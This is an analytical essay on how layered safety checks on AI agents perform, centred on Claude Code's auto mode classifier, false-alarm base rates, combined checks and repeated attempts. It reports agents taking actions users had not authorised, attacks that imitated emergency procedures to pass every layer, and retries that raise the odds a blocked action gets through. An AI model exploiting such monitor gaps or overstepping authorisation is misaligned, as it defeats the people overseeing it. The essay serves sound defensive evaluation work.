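It is difficult to test a commercial product on the same actions as the other methods. Claude Code's auto mode judges only calls that its agent makes, so the testers used the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, to get the agent to propose each call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as consent. The agent never made some of the calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer actions than the other methods' scores.

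Adding one control at a time takes less work. Red Hat (2026) designed a test of an agent on a Kubernetes cluster, with 91 prompts at each of three levels of control. The first level has no controls, the second adds a sandbox and network limits, and the third adds a prompt injection classifier. The difference between neighbouring levels estimates the effect of each addition. Mesioye and colleagues could have done something similar by running the sandbox with and without the kernel probes.

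### One destructive action in 10,000

Attacks made up two thirds of the prompts in the Sentinels study. In everyday work, nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to detect attacks does.

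Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions and one is destructive. A check with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reports for auto mode, will flag about 40 of the 9,999 harmless actions:

9,999 × 0.004 ≈ 40

Even if the check also catches the destructive action, only one alarm in 41 is real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (auto mode's first stage alone) | 850 | 0.1% |
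| 0.4% (both stages) | 40 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

In general, let r be the share of actions that are destructive, d the share of those that the check detects, and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

With auto mode's detection rate of 83%, 2.0% of the alarms in the example would be real. The example assumes that one action in 10,000 is destructive, but nobody has measured the true rate. If one action in 100 were destructive, about two thirds of the alarms would be real.

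How much 40 false alarms matter depends on whether the agent or a person has to deal with them. Anthropic points out that a false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. That is a small delay to accept for protecting a database. If a person has to investigate every alarm from a log, the same 40 alarms could take a day's work. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites research finding that repeated false warnings also reduce people's trust in a monitor and their willingness to respond to the next warning.

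A rate of 0.4% is also unusually low for a check that relies on a language model. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asked models to read samples of agents' work and flag decisions the user should hear about. Across three benchmarks, the models wrongly flagged 12% to 88% of the samples with nothing to report. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna found 90% of the important decisions but also flagged 88% of the samples with nothing to report. The task is harder than judging ordinary tool calls, and each set had only 50 samples, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

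Auto mode did far worse on a test closer to infrastructure work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with four kinds of operations task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build files. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode missed 115 of them (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

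This is compatible with Anthropic's 17% miss rate because the experimenters deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic sampled real sessions. But operations teams often have to choose between similar targets, as Grigorev did with his duplicates and originals, so the harder, side-by-side test may be more relevant to them.

Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action without review. Of the 115 unauthorised actions that were missed, the published rates imply that the classifier reviewed and allowed 64, and that the other 51 never reached it. A better classifier could therefore have prevented at most 64 of the misses.

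### What happens when a team combines checks

A team can combine two checks in opposite ways. It can block an action if either check objects, which reduces misses but blocks more harmless work. Or it can block only if both object, which does the reverse. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of destructive actions that the two checks miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of harmless actions that they block. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one check makes an error by the other no more or less likely, then

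- blocking if either objects misses m₁·m₂ and falsely blocks f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂,
- blocking only if both object misses m₁ + m₂ − m₁·m₂ and falsely blocks f₁·f₂.

Suppose each check misses 20% of destructive actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| | Block if either objects | Block only if both object |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, if errors are independent | 4% | 36% |
| Misses, whatever the connection | 0% to 20% | 20% to 40% |
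| False blocks, if errors are independent | 2% | 0.01% |
| False blocks, whatever the connection | 1% to 2% | 0% to 1% |

At worst, the second check adds nothing. This happens if both checks miss exactly the same actions.

Auto mode, for example, blocks an action only if both of its stages object. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but it also cleared about 11% of the dangerous ones. Both stages read the same text and so lack the same facts, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

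Checks of different kinds can also share a weakness. Suppose a plan rule and a gateway both use the same list of production databases, and 15% of destructive actions affect databases missing from it. Each check misses those actions and another 5% for unrelated reasons, or 20% in total. Even if the remaining errors are independent, the two checks together miss about 15.3% of destructive actions, nearly four times the 4% found by multiplying their miss rates. Completing the list would reduce misses far more than adding a third check that uses it.

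Attackers look for an action that passes every check, so the layers' errors are correlated. The two successful attacks in the Sentinels study imitated emergency recovery procedures and got past all three layers. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates would be a poor estimate of how often an attacker who reuses that method would succeed.

The best way to reduce shared errors is to give the checks different information. Anthropic does this in its defence against prompt injection. One program scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. The second check, a classifier, never receives that material, so the same text can't directly deceive both. Anthropic reasons that an attack is much less likely to get past both, but it gives no figure for how often attacks do so.

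Repeated attempts can undo much of the benefit. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions, and an agent makes seven different attempts with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83⁷ ≈ 73%

Claude Code limits repeated attempts by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At least one of three independent attempts would still succeed 43% of the time. A fixed rule at the interface has an advantage because it produces the same result for the same request every time. The calendar gate refused all seven calls and would have refused another attempt with a different password.

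If every action must pass every check, the order of the checks usually affects only how long they take and which one rejects a bad action. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts each tool call through six checks and places the only one that uses a language model fifth. That check takes 358 milliseconds, while the check on the agent's permission level takes about a thousandth of a millisecond. A call that fails an earlier check skips the slow one, but harmless calls must pass all six, so the order saves little time when nearly all calls are harmless.

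Restrictions can also get lost between the layers. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. In infrastructure, the same thing happens when someone approves the deletion of `orders-copy` and the agent receives a role that can delete any database. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is to compare the effects that the controls allow with the effects that the policy permits. If E is the first set and P the second, then every member of E must also be in P:

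E ⊆ P

For this comparison, E has to cover every route to the resource, including a direct API call with a forgotten token.
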